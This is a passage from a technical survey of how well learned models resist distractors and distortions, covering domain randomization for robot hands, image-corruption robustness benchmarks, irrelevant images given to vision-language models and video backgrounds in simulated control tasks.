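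Physical disturbances change what the hand should do, so they are not distractors in the strict sense. A slippery cube needs a different grip, and a policy that ignored the change would drop it. The blanket is a distortion because it hides part of the signal. The toy giraffe is a distractor only for the camera network, which should report the same cube position whether or not the toy is in view. The tests did not separate the effect of seeing the giraffe from that of being poked with it.

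The training procedure still applies to distractors. A designer can start with a few, test the model at the hardest current level and add more when it performs well, as a later project did with noise for LLM agents. This maintains the mix of successes and failures that GRPO needs. However, automatic widening only extends the ranges that somebody has listed. It could increase the number of toys on a table from one to twelve, but it could not add a background video if nobody had listed that as an option.

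### Adapting instead of ignoring

Sometimes no single reaction suits every environment. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a simple example. A position x changes according to

x_{t+1} = a·x_t + u_t

where a is either 1.1 or −1.1 and the controller chooses the push u to bring x towards zero. Suppose the controller uses only the current position, with u_t = k·x_t. Then x shrinks only if |a + k| < 1. For a = 1.1 this requires k between −2.1 and −0.1, and for a = −1.1 it requires k between 0.1 and 2.1. No value of k does both.

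A controller that remembers the previous position can use u_t = −0.21·x_{t−1}, which works in both cases. Starting from 1, with no earlier movement, the positions for a = 1.1 are 1.1, 1.0, 0.87 and 0.75. For a = −1.1 they are −1.1, 1.0, −0.87 and 0.75. Successive positions have the same sign when a = 1.1 and opposite signs when a = −1.1, so remembering the previous position gives the controller the information it needs.

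OpenAI proposed that something similar happens in the robot hand. If the environments are varied enough, the network can't memorize a solution for each, and no fixed behaviour works in all of them. Training should then favour a policy that learns about its surroundings during each attempt. Engineers call this system identification, and Akkaya and colleagues call it emergent meta-learning.

They tested the idea in 10,000 simulated trials of 50 flips each. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones settled at around 4 seconds. When they erased the policy's memory partway through, the next flips were slower and then sped up again. Changing the simulated physics had a similar effect and also caused more failures. They also disabled a random joint, which was not among the listed variations. Unlike the tests with the glove and the giraffe, this one was properly scored. Failures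 jumped and then gradually declined, though the hand never did as well as with all its joints working.

They also trained a small network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was close to chance at the start of an attempt but soon exceeded 80%. For the cube's mass, accuracy was only 50–60%, perhaps because mass matters less for turning the faces.

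This evidence has limits. Erasing the memory slowed the hand much less than starting a new trial did, so some of the early slowness came from the cube's awkward starting position. The timings also include only trials that reached all 50 flips. And a memory can contain the cube's size without the policy using that information.

Experiments on real robots give more direct evidence that memory matters. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, the policy with memory averaged 18.8 successes per trial over 10 trials on the real hand, against 4.7 for a policy without it. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) compared two policies for pushing an object with a robot arm, one with a learned memory and one given a record of recent steps. They did about equally well in simulation, but the policy with the learned memory did better on the real arm.

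Because the hand adapts through memory, it is most likely to fail early in an attempt, before it has learned much about the cube. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) argues that under severe disturbances, policies that adapt this way struggle to recover the physical information they need and so react late. Estimating physical properties explicitly can help. In *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026), a walking robot with an 8 kg load crossed a narrow beam in 91.7% of attempts when it relied on implicit adaptation, and in 95.3% when it also estimated properties of the load.

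### How wide to randomize

Chen and Hu proved how much a randomized policy can lose by not knowing the real environment. Suppose there are M possible environments, one of which is the real one, and an attempt lasts T steps. If the policy has a memory and is the best possible on average, its total shortfall is at most of the order of

D · √( M³ · T · log(MT) )

where D bounds the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. The total grows more slowly than T, so the loss per step approaches zero in long attempts. Without memory, the total loss can grow in proportion to T in the worst case.

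When settings come from continuous ranges, the main term of their bound is divided by the probability of drawing an environment close to the real one. Doubling the width of one range that already contains the real value halves that probability, and doubling ten such ranges divides it by 1,024. The actual loss may be far smaller than this upper bound, but the bound gives a theoretical reason not to make the ranges wider than necessary. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies one alternative, fitting the distribution to recorded data from the real system before training.

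Fujinami and colleagues proved that a standard training method finds the best controller of a given memory length, provided the randomized systems are sufficiently similar and training starts from a controller that stabilizes them all. If the unknown is whether a push moves x up or down, no linear controller can stabilize both systems, even with memory. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a case in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality, but a policy trained on them still breaks the safety limit on the real system.

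Experiments also show that randomizing too widely can worsen performance. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of randomization ranges for a humanoid robot. The typical error in its forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 with intermediate ones and 0.27 with wide ones. Wide ranges can make a policy overcautious, because it favours actions that are safe under all the simulated conditions. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that narrow randomization often helped and that broadening it could undo some of the gain. The best width depended on the task and the learning algorithm.

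Gradual widening remains common, often in simpler forms than OpenAI's. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), a single coefficient scales all the ranges. It rises by 0.01 when a robot finishes an attempt without falling and stays close to the target speed, and otherwise drops by 0.01. *HORIZON* (2026) saves the policy before each expansion so it can undo an expansion that goes badly or try a smaller one. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) trained a controller to swing up a pendulum on a cart, widening the ranges from 0 to 10% over 500 attempts on a fixed schedule. The controller learned faster than with full randomization from the start. Gradual widening makes wide ranges easier to learn, but the policy must still compromise between environments that need different actions.

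A policy for both slippery and sticky cubes has to compromise between them unless it can tell them apart. True distractors should not require such a compromise, because the correct action is the same with one irrelevant object in view or with twenty. Too much variety could still slow learning, or teach a model to discount information it needs.

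## Image recognition trained on distorted or cluttered pictures

Trials on real robots are slow, so few robot experiments tested a whole family of variations that was left out of training. Such tests are much easier with image classifiers, because researchers can distort photographs in a dozen ways, train a network on each version and test every network on all the others. Most of this research uses distortions such as noise and blur rather than distractors, but it still shows how far resistance can extend beyond the variations in the training set. More recently, researchers have also trained models with true distractors by placing irrelevant images beside the relevant one.

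### Leaving out one kind of noise

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared how well people and networks sort distorted pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on a category. They gave nearly 83,000 answers across twelve kinds of distortion. Networks trained on ordinary photographs roughly matched people when only the colours changed but did worse on the other distortions, and with strong noise one network classified almost every picture as a bottle.

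Geirhos and colleagues trained networks of a standard design, ResNet-50, each on pictures with one kind of distortion at a range of strengths. Each network beat human observers by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. On other distortions, the training sometimes helped slightly and sometimes did harm. It failed most strikingly to carry over between uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to a person, but a network trained on one was close to guessing on the other.

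More variety in training did not solve the problem. Mixing uniform noise with one other distortion improved accuracy on a few distortions outside the training set. However, these networks had also trained for twice as long, and a network that saw only uniform noise improved with longer training too. Finally, Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on everything except one type of noise. Both learned to handle all eight kinds of picture in their training sets. On the missing noise they were right only 11% to 14% of the time, where guessing gives 6.25% and a specialist gets more than 70%. Starting from the level of guessing, they covered at most about an eighth of the distance to the specialist:

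(14 − 6.25) / (70 − 6.25) ≈ 0.12

Few experiments test a held-out family so cleanly. The missing noise was hard enough that networks not trained on it scored near chance, so a high score would have been evidence of generalization. The specialist shows that the same architecture can cope with this noise, and a network trained only on ordinary photographs serves as the control. The training set also contained a closely related noise, so the missing noise was not unreasonably far from the training data. The experiment's main limits are that it concerns distortions, that the noise was strong, and that only the two types of noise were ever left out of training.

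### Milder noise and broader mixtures

Other researchers got more encouraging results on ImageNet-C, a widely used set of test photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, researchers took a ResNet-50 that could already classify ordinary photographs and trained it further on batches in which half the images were clean and half contained Gaussian noise, which adds to each pixel a random amount drawn from a bell curve. They also tuned the strength of the noise, which mattered a great deal.

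With the best setting, noise training raised accuracy on the 12 non-noise corruptions (blur, weather and digital effects) from 42.3% to 47.1%. The gain was much larger on the three noise corruptions, where the published averages imply a rise from about 27% to 59%. Accuracy on clean images barely changed, going from 76.1% to 75.9%. Training against a second network that searched for the most harmful noise raised the non-noise average only slightly further, to 47.7%.

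This result seems to contradict that of Geirhos and colleagues, but the experiments differed in important ways. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* points out that the 2018 experiments used much stronger noise. The 2018 experiments also trained networks from scratch. The later test was milder. An ordinary ResNet-50 already classified 42% of the blurred, foggy or compressed pictures correctly, choosing among 1,000 categories, while the earlier networks were close to guessing on the type of noise left out of their training. Noise training may help modestly with pictures that a network can already partly recognize, but not with those where it fails completely.

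Mixing several kinds of image change works better than noise alone. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) built each training image from three altered copies of a photograph. It applied one to three random operations to each copy, such as rotating it, shifting it sideways or reducing its number of colour levels. It then blended the copies with random weights and blended the result with the original. Similar changes are common in training simulated robots to act from camera images.

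The network also learned to give the same answer for the original and for two such blends. The loss was

loss = L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

Here p₀ is the network's predicted category probabilities for the original image, p₁ and p₂ are those for the blends, and y is the correct category. L is the usual classification loss. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the three predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. The constant λ sets the weight given to agreement.

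Hendrycks and colleagues excluded from training every operation that coincided with a corruption in ImageNet-C, such as changes in contrast or brightness. A ResNet-50 trained this way still did better on all 15 corruptions. Its mean corruption error, measured relative to the errors of the older network AlexNet, fell from 80.6% to 68.4%. Its error rate on clean images also fell slightly, from 23.9% to 22.4%. On a benchmark of smaller pictures, random chains of operations alone cut the error from 26.9% to 17.0%, and adding blending and the agreement term cut it to 11.2%, so the variety of operations accounted for more than half of the improvement.

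### How similar are the training and test distortions?

Removing the exact test corruptions from training doesn't guarantee that the test is new to the network. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed this with motion blur in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. Networks trained on overlaid copies of shifted or rotated pictures did much better on motion blur, while networks trained on colour changes did not improve on it. The first group's training contained no operation called blur, but overlaying shifted copies of a picture makes it look blurred.

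To measure such similarities, they used a network trained on ordinary images. Its last hidden layer turns an image x into a list of numbers, f̂(x). They described an image change t by its average effect on that list:

f(t) = E_x [ f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x) ]

Two changes are close together if they move the numbers in similar directions by similar amounts. The Minimal Sample Distance between a training scheme and a corruption is then

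MSD = min_{a∈A} ‖ f(a) − E_c[ f(c) ] ‖

where A is a large random sample of the image changes that the scheme produces, and the expectation averages over random versions c of the corruption.

The formula measures the distance from the corruption to the nearest training example, not to the average of the examples. Suppose a single number describes each change, the corruption is at 10, and a scheme produces changes at 0, 0, 0 and 9. The average is 2.25, which is 7.75 away from the corruption, but the nearest example is only 1 away. The nearest example seems to be what matters. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, the networks still performed well on images with impulse noise until its share of the training images was almost zero.

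They then took nine basic operations and trained a network with each possible subset, giving 2⁹ = 512 training schemes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between Minimal Sample Distance and test error was above 0.6, where 1 would mean that distance and error rank the schemes identically. The measure worked poorly for brightness, perhaps because brightness varies so much between pictures. The correlation doesn't prove that similarity lowers error, but the individual cases fit that explanation. For example, including sideways shifts reduced both the distance to motion blur and the error on it.

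If similarity explains much of the success on ImageNet-C, the same methods should do worse on corruptions that are unlike it. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and selected the ten that lay furthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space. They set the strengths so that an ordinary network made about as many errors as before. The error rates below are theirs, and the last column compares each method's improvement over ordinary training on the two sets:

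| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Improvement that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |

AutoAugment combines image operations that a search program selected, and DeepAugment alters a picture's representation inside another network. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the picture. It was about as good as AugMix on ImageNet-C, but on the new set of dissimilar corruptions it kept almost none of its advantage, while AugMix kept more than half. Five robust models that don't rely mainly on altered training images showed no consistent decline on the new set, so it wasn't harder in general.

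The percentages depend on which new corruptions are in the set. Nearly all the methods did much better than ordinary training on blue sample noise, which resembles the impulse noise in ImageNet-C even though the two are far apart by the distance measure. With that corruption and a checkerboard pattern excluded, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian were hardly better than ordinary training (errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4%), while AugMix still did better, at 54.3%. On a corruption that scatters sparkles over the picture, even DeepAugment and AugMix combined lowered the error by only about 2 points.

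Mintun and colleagues suggest treating each kind of image change as a single example for a network that has to learn to resist corruption in general. Most training schemes include only about ten kinds, whereas the training set for an ordinary learning problem contains thousands of examples. Millions of randomly distorted pictures can therefore still be a very small sample of the kinds of distortion that exist. A broad scheme is more likely to include something close to the distortions that come up at test time, and adding unrelated operations usually does little harm.

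### Models pretrained on images from the web

Large vision models now learn from enormous collections of web images, which makes it much harder to know what kinds of distortion were in their training data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures in one such collection, LAION-400M. A model trained on it may therefore score well on ImageNet-C only because it was trained on similar distortions. The team designed six artificial distortions that are unlikely to appear on the web. One replaces each tile of a picture with a different photograph of similar colour, and another redraws the picture as short vertical lines.

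The study tested 19 people and dozens of models on images from 16 categories. Averaged over all distortions and strengths, the best human observer scored 55.2% and the average one 47.0%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%, while EVA-G, a much larger model, scored 67.5%. In 2018, people clearly handled unfamiliar distortions better than networks did. By 2025, the best models matched or beat people, even on distortions that were probably new to the models.

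To check that the pictures still contained enough information, Li and colleagues trained one model, ViT-H, further on the same six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57.3% to about 88%. The retrained model provides a specialist for comparison, though this was not a held-out-family test. Before the extra training, ViT-H scored about 63% of the way from guessing to the specialist's accuracy, compared with at most 12% for the networks of 2018. The distortions and their strengths differ between the two experiments, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that models now generalize much better to new distortions.

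Besides pretraining on web images, model size and other design choices probably matter, since ViT-B, a smaller model pretrained on LAION images, averaged only 36.4%. Some of the success may also come from shortcuts. In one distortion, small patches from other photographs cover 66% to 92% of the object. EVA-G was right in 53.4% of these pictures and the best human observer in 35.7%. Li and colleagues suspect that models recognize some of the objects from visible bits of background. They also suggest that learning to fill in hidden parts of images, which was part of EVA's training, helps with covered objects.

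### Clutter around the target

Those patches resemble clutter, but they mostly hide the object, so they are closer to distortions than to distractors. In an earlier experiment that left the target fully visible, Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, trained small networks to recognize an even digit with an odd digit on either side, always 120 pixels away during training. At that spacing, the networks recognized the target better than when it stood alone. At 240 pixels, accuracy fell below the level for isolated digits.

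Volokitin and colleagues showed with digits that a network can fail with a familiar kind of distractor if its position is new. They went too far in concluding that a network would have to train on every possible arrangement to resist all clutter, which is infeasible. Their training never varied the spacing, so the networks had no reason to learn a rule that works at other distances. Tobin and colleagues scattered their distractors at random, and their detectors coped with new arrangements of solids on a real table. Architecture can also provide some resistance, as it did for the robot model SGRv2. A second design in the digit experiments, which examines the centre of the image in finer detail, could recognize digits near the centre among clutter after training only on isolated digits.

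### Irrelevant images beside the right one

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a multiple-choice question about one image and added up to five irrelevant images. The 9,052 questions came from five benchmarks that test skills such as counting, comparing sizes and judging where objects are. For most benchmarks, the researchers rejected any added image that might support an answer to the question.

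With five distractors, average accuracy across the three models fell by 13.3 percentage points. Part of the drop might have come from the longer input, so Huynh and colleagues replaced the irrelevant images with black ones of the same size. Accuracy then fell by only 3.2 points. About three quarters of the original drop therefore came from the content of the distractors.

Qwen2.5-VL could find the relevant image but could not disregard the others. It picked the right image more than 81% of the time on every benchmark, even with five distractors, but still lost 13.1 points of accuracy when answering. Telling it which image to use recovered only 2.3 of those points. When it had chosen correctly and the researchers removed the other images, its accuracy returned to normal. Another model, LLaVA-OneVision, had serious trouble finding the relevant image and often picked the second one regardless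 of where the right one was.

To find out how the distractors interfered, Huynh and colleagues blocked some of the attention connections that carry information between parts of the input in Qwen2.5-VL. They worked with 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly without distractors but not with five, and 4,118 that it answered correctly both ways. To count as correct, an answer had to stay right however they rotated the order of the options. In the middle layers (9 to 17, where the model has layers 0 to 27), the results were:

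| Blocked connection | Failures repaired | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| From distractors to everything else | 56% | 5% |
| From distractors to the text after the images | 47% | 5% |
| From distractors to the final position only | 3% | 2% |
| From all earlier input to each image | 10% | 57% |

The model produces its answer at the final position. Blocking that position's direct connections to the irrelevant images hardly helped, but blocking the connections from all the text to those images repaired almost half of the failures. This suggests that information from the irrelevant images first mixes with the model's representation of the question and reaches the answer from there. The evidence is causal because it comes from changing the connections and observing the effect on the answers, but it covers only one model.

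The last row is less informative than it looks, because that block also cuts off the relevant image from everything before it. The model never trained under such a restriction, so the damage is unsurprising. The 47% is close to what Kukreja and colleagues recovered by blocking a few attention heads in text-only models. Both experiments suggest that a fairly small part of the network is an important route for distraction.

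### Training for the same answer with and without distractors

Blocking is impractical when nobody has labelled the distractors, so Huynh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to resist them instead. Each training question appeared with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 irrelevant images. Like AugMix, the method rewards agreement between predictions. The loss was

loss = L_CE + (λ/4) · Σ_N KL( p₀ ‖ p_N ), with N = 1, 2, 4, 8

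L_CE is the usual loss for choosing the correct option, and p_N is the set of probabilities that the model gives to the options when N distractors are present. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p_N has moved from p₀. Suppose there are two options and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 without distractors, but 0.6 and 0.4 with them. The preferred option is still the same, but the divergence is

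0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23

so training pushes the model to restore its confidence. The program treats p₀ as fixed when it calculates this term, which prevents the model from reducing the penalty by making its undistracted answers worse.

The 12,708 training questions came from other datasets than the test benchmarks and covered everyday scenes, science diagrams, medical images and geometry. A control model trained on the same questions and distractors without the agreement term. These are the accuracies averaged over the five benchmarks, again counting an answer only if it stayed right under every rotation of the options:

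| Training | No distractors | Five distractors | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 51.4% | 27% |
| Distractors | 72.0% | 64.1% | 11% |
| Distractors and agreement term | 74.8% | 67.0% | 10% |

Training with distractors cut the relative loss by more than half. The agreement term raised accuracy by about 3 points both with and without distractors, so on average it made the model more accurate rather than more resistant to distraction. It helped most where training with distractors alone did harm. On MIMIC, a counting benchmark, such training lowered accuracy on inputs without distractors from 68.0% to 61.2%, and adding the agreement term kept it at 67.9%. The term's advantage may be slightly overstated, because its weight, λ = 1, was the best of four compared on these same benchmarks.

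The experiment lacks a further control, a model trained on the same questions without distractors, so some of the improvement could come from extra practice with multiple-choice questions. Practice probably explains part of the result for CLEVR, a benchmark of simple computer-drawn objects, where accuracy without distractors also rose a lot. It can't explain the result for What'sUp, a benchmark that asks where objects are. Training with distractors lowered What'sUp accuracy without distractors from 92.2% to 85.9% but raised accuracy with five distractors from 52.7% to 71.6%, so the distractors in training must have mattered.

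In both training and testing, each distractor was a separate, irrelevant image beside the relevant one, so none of the tests of the trained model used a new kind of distractor. The tests also used at most five distractors, while training had included up to eight. The questions and types of picture were new, however, which makes this a demanding test of whether resistance carries over to new tasks. A model that had practised ignoring irrelevant geometry diagrams and medical images had to ignore irrelevant photographs and computer-drawn scenes. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that they sampled the distractors at random and leave open how particular properties of a distractor affect resistance.

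After training, the words of the question also attended less to the distractors and more to the relevant image in the model's middle layers. This happened with or without the agreement term, so it seems to come from training with distractors. In terms of the linear model, training weakened a route by which distractors reach the answer. If irrelevant captions or extra objects within the relevant picture use the same route, the model should have become better at ignoring them too. But it might have learned to ignore only separate images that don't match the question. Testing it with captions or added objects would help distinguish these possibilities.

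## Simulated robots trained and tested with changing video backgrounds

A robot that steers by camera has to ignore irrelevant surroundings at every step, and each action affects what it sees next, whereas a vision-language model answering a question about an image has to ignore irrelevant pictures only once. Researchers study this mostly with simulated robots that learn control from pixels, meaning they receive camera images but not the positions and speeds of their joints. The usual testbed is the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of tasks such as making a two-legged figure walk or catching a ball in a cup. Each attempt earns up to 1,000 points. An agent trained in the original scenes never has to learn what to ignore, because the background is plain and unchanging and everything that moves matters.

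### Videos, colours and a moving camera

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds three kinds of distractor to six of these tasks. Real videos play behind the robot, the colours of the robot and other objects drift, and the camera moves and tilts. The physics and the correct actions stay the same. Only the videos are distractors in the narrow sense of being separate from the signal, because the colour and camera changes also alter how the robot looks.

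A difficulty setting between 0 and 1 controls the size of each change. At 0.1, the camera can swing up to 9 degrees in each direction the program varies, and at 0.2, up to 18 degrees.

Stone and colleagues first trained agents on the plain scenes. Those that also trained on randomly cropped images did better, averaging between 801 and 836 points. The team then tested the agents with one type of distractor at a time. The best agents lost half their score at a camera difficulty of 0.2 or at a colour difficulty of 0.6, which is a drastic change of colour. Videos halved their score even when blended into the plain background at less than 10% strength.

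Training with the distractors helped a lot against videos, somewhat against camera movement and hardly at all against colour changes, which the agents already handled fairly well. Adding more training videos, up to 60, raised scores on 30 unseen videos at first, but scores then levelled off, even though the test used the same kind of distraction as the training.

The distractors lowered performance more in combination than their separate effects would suggest. The table shows relative losses for two learning algorithms, SAC and QT-Opt, both trained and tested with moving distractors. The easy setting has a difficulty of 0.1 and four videos, and the medium setting has a difficulty of 0.2 and eight videos.

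| Setting | Algorithm | Camera | Colour | Video | All three, if independent | All three, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | SAC | 28% | 20% | 25% | 57% | 68% |
| Easy | QT-Opt | 20% | 3% | 13% | 32% | 58% |
| Medium | SAC | 55% | 29% | 19% | 74% | 89% |
| Medium | QT-Opt | 48% | 9% | 17% | 61% | 87% |

If the effects were independent, QT-Opt in the easy setting would keep 0.80 × 0.97 × 0.87 = 68% of its score, but it kept only 42%. In the medium setting, the agents barely beat an agent whose camera faced backwards and couldn't see the task. An agent that copes with each family of distractions separately can therefore still fail when they occur together.

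### Two training videos and thirty new ones

Since adding videos soon stops helping, it may be better to learn more from a few. That is the idea behind policy similarity embeddings, which Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. If two images call for the same behaviour, the network should represent them in the same way, whatever is playing in the background. The method has four steps:

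1. Train an ordinary agent on the training videos to get an approximately optimal policy π.
2. Take a state x from an attempt with one video and a state y from an attempt with another, and measure how differently π behaves from there on. When every action has a definite outcome, the distance is

d(x, y) = Σ_t γ^t · ‖π(x_t) − π(y_t)‖

where x_t and y_t are the states t steps later and γ is a number slightly below 1. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the best actions differ by 1 two steps from now but otherwise agree. The distance is then 0.9² = 0.81. If they always agree, it is zero.

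3. Convert the distance to a similarity, Γ = exp(−d/β), which is 1 for identical behaviour, and find the state x̃ in the first attempt that is most similar to y.
4. Train the new agent with its usual reinforcement learning loss plus

ℓ = −log [ Γ(x̃,y)·e^{λs(x̃,y)} / ( Γ(x̃,y)·e^{λs(x̃,y)} + Σ_{x′} (1 − Γ(x′,y))·e^{λs(x′,y)} ) ]

Here s measures how closely the network's internal representations of two states align, x′ runs over the other states in the first attempt, and β and λ are constants. Lowering the loss pulls y towards x̃ and pushes it away from states that call for different behaviour. A state x′ that calls for exactly the same behaviour as y has weight 1 − Γ = 0, so the loss doesn't push y away from it.

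Agarwal and colleagues trained agents with 2 background videos and tested them on 30 new ones. In the fairest comparison, both agents started from the same pretrained policy and used DrQ, a method that randomly shifts or crops the images slightly. Across the six tasks, the agent without the embeddings averaged 679 points and the agent with them averaged 739. The gain was largest for walking, from 709 to 829. Stone and colleagues' DrQ agent averaged 808 on plain scenes. Relative to that score, the loss would be about 16% without the embeddings and 9% with them. These figures are probably too low, because the pretrained agents had trained for longer.

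Both agents trained with videos, so the experiment shows the value of the embeddings rather than of training with distractors. It also tested the agents only on the same kind of distractor they had trained with. In a simpler test with linear controllers, Agarwal and colleagues used distractors that correlated with the right actions in two training environments. Every method solved those environments, but only the one that merged states with near-zero distance between them stayed close to optimal when the distractors changed. Because of the correlation, training rewarded the other methods for relying on the distractors, which is worse than merely not penalizing them for it.

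### Overlaid photographs and a learned mask

Training on plain scenes and altering the recorded images is another option. Such alterations are called data augmentation, and they amount to domain randomization after the simulator has drawn the picture. Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2024), in *MaDi*, used an overlay that mixes each camera image in equal parts with a random photograph:

augmented image = 0.5 · camera image + 0.5 · photograph

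Their agents have two main networks. The critic estimates Q(o, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a when the camera shows o. The actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. MaDi adds a third network, the masker, which has only three layers and works as follows:

1. For each camera frame, it produces a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel.
2. The program multiplies each pixel by its number, so that 0 makes the pixel black and 1 leaves it unchanged.
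3. The actor and critic receive only the masked images.
4. The critic's error adjusts the masker along with the critic, so nobody has to label which pixels matter.

If the masker hides part of the robot, the critic's estimates get worse, and training undoes the change. A background pixel varies with each new photograph while the right estimate stays the same, so any influence the pixel has on the critic adds to the error. Darkening the pixel removes that influence. Without the overlay, the background never changes, so darkening it does little to reduce the error, just as changing the linear model's weight on a distractor that was always zero did nothing to reduce its error.

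Grooten and colleagues tested the agents on two sets of unseen videos. The easy set leaves the floor visible, while in the hard set the video covers it too. The average scores over six tasks were:

| Agent | Training images | Mask | Plain scene | Easy videos | Hard videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Unaltered | No | 642 | 563 | 175 |
| MaDi without overlay | Unaltered | Yes | | | 183 |
| DrQ | Small shifts | No | 891 | 763 | 179 |
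| SVEA | Overlay | No | 875 | 845 | 481 |
| MaDi | Overlay | Yes | 865 | 863 | 664 |

The mask did not help without the overlay. With both, the relative loss on hard videos was 23%, compared with 45% for SVEA, an earlier method that uses the overlay without a mask. The advantage varied by task, and SVEA did slightly better on walking (526 against 504).

The kind of augmentation also mattered. When Grooten and colleagues replaced the overlay with random convolution, which alters an image's colours and textures by passing it through a random filter, MaDi's average on hard videos fell from 664 to 156. Much as with image distortions, resistance depended on how closely the training variations resembled the test. The overlay photographs come from Places365, a collection of pictures of places, and the hard backgrounds come from RealEstate10K, a collection of property videos, according to *StarWM*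 (2026). Although the agents had never trained with a moving background, the still pictures in the overlay were fairly similar to the test videos.

A trial with a real robot arm gave a more mixed result. The arm had to move its camera towards a red dot on a screen, and videos played around the dot during testing but not training. Near the end of each attempt, MaDi's average reward per step was 1.95 in training and 0.74 in testing, while SVEA's was 1.18 and 0.47. MaDi did better in both conditions, but its reward fell by almost the same proportion as SVEA's (62% and 60%). The mask seems to have improved the arm's general performance more than its resistance to distraction.

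Grooten and colleagues also tried training directly on video backgrounds in preliminary experiments, but every algorithm performed badly. They suggest that agents need some clean data first. Agarwal and colleagues trained on videos successfully, but they used only two. The number of videos may explain the difference, since Stone and colleagues found that scores fell even on the training videos as they added more. A curriculum that begins with plain scenes might help, though Grooten and colleagues left that for future work.

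### Why augmentation can destabilize reinforcement learning

In image recognition, a picture of a dog keeps the label "dog" however much one distorts it. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed labels, because the critic learns partly from its own estimates. After an action a earns reward r and leads to a new image o′, the critic's target is

y = r + γ · Q(o′, a′)

where a′ is the actor's next action. Suppose r = 1, γ = 0.99 and the critic's estimate for the plain image o′ is 100, so the target is 100. If one overlay changes the estimate to 60 and another changes it to 140, the target becomes 60.4 or 139.6, although nothing relevant has changed. The critic then trains on these noisy targets and uses the results to compute later ones. The actor learns from the critic's ratings, and its actions determine what new data the agent collects, so errors can feed on themselves.

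SVEA avoids part of the problem by altering only the image o for which the critic makes its current estimate. It computes the target from the plain image o′ and trains the actor only on plain images. The actor can still become resistant to distraction because it shares an encoder with the critic, and the encoder can learn to produce the same output for an image and its altered version.

In *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024) point out that this works for colours and textures but not for changes of position. Rotating an image also moves the features in a convolutional encoder's output, so the actor receives an input it never trained on. Even with colours, the critic may learn to correct for the alteration after the encoder, which doesn't help the actor.

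Their method, SADA, alters the actor's input as well but keeps plain images wherever the program needs a reliable number:

critic: minimize | Q(aug(o), a) − ( r + γ · Q̄(o′, a′) ) |

actor: maximize Q( o, π(aug(o)) )

Here aug is a random alteration and Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. The actor must choose a good action from an altered image, but the critic rates that action using the original. Both networks also train on unaltered copies of the same images.

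Almuzairee and colleagues trained agents with six kinds of strong alteration. Three were geometric (shifting, rotating or both) and three were photometric (random convolution, overlays or both). The average scores in unseen test scenes were:

| Where training used the alterations | Shifts and rotations | Colours and videos |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (DrQ) | 184 | 322 |
| Everywhere | 217 | 246 |
| Critic's input only (SVEA) | 232 | 527 |
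| Actor's input only | 655 | 432 |
| Actor's and critic's inputs (SADA) | 690 | 658 |

Agents trained with every image strongly altered did worse on tests with changed colours and videos than agents trained with no strong alteration. SVEA included rotations in training but scored only 232, which shows that including them isn't enough if the actor isn't trained on them. Which part of the algorithm receives the variation can matter as much as the amount.

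### From colours to viewpoints, and the reverse

SADA makes agents resistant to both families by training on both. Almuzairee and colleagues did not directly test whether training on one family protects against the other. When they trained agents on only one family, they tested them only on that family.

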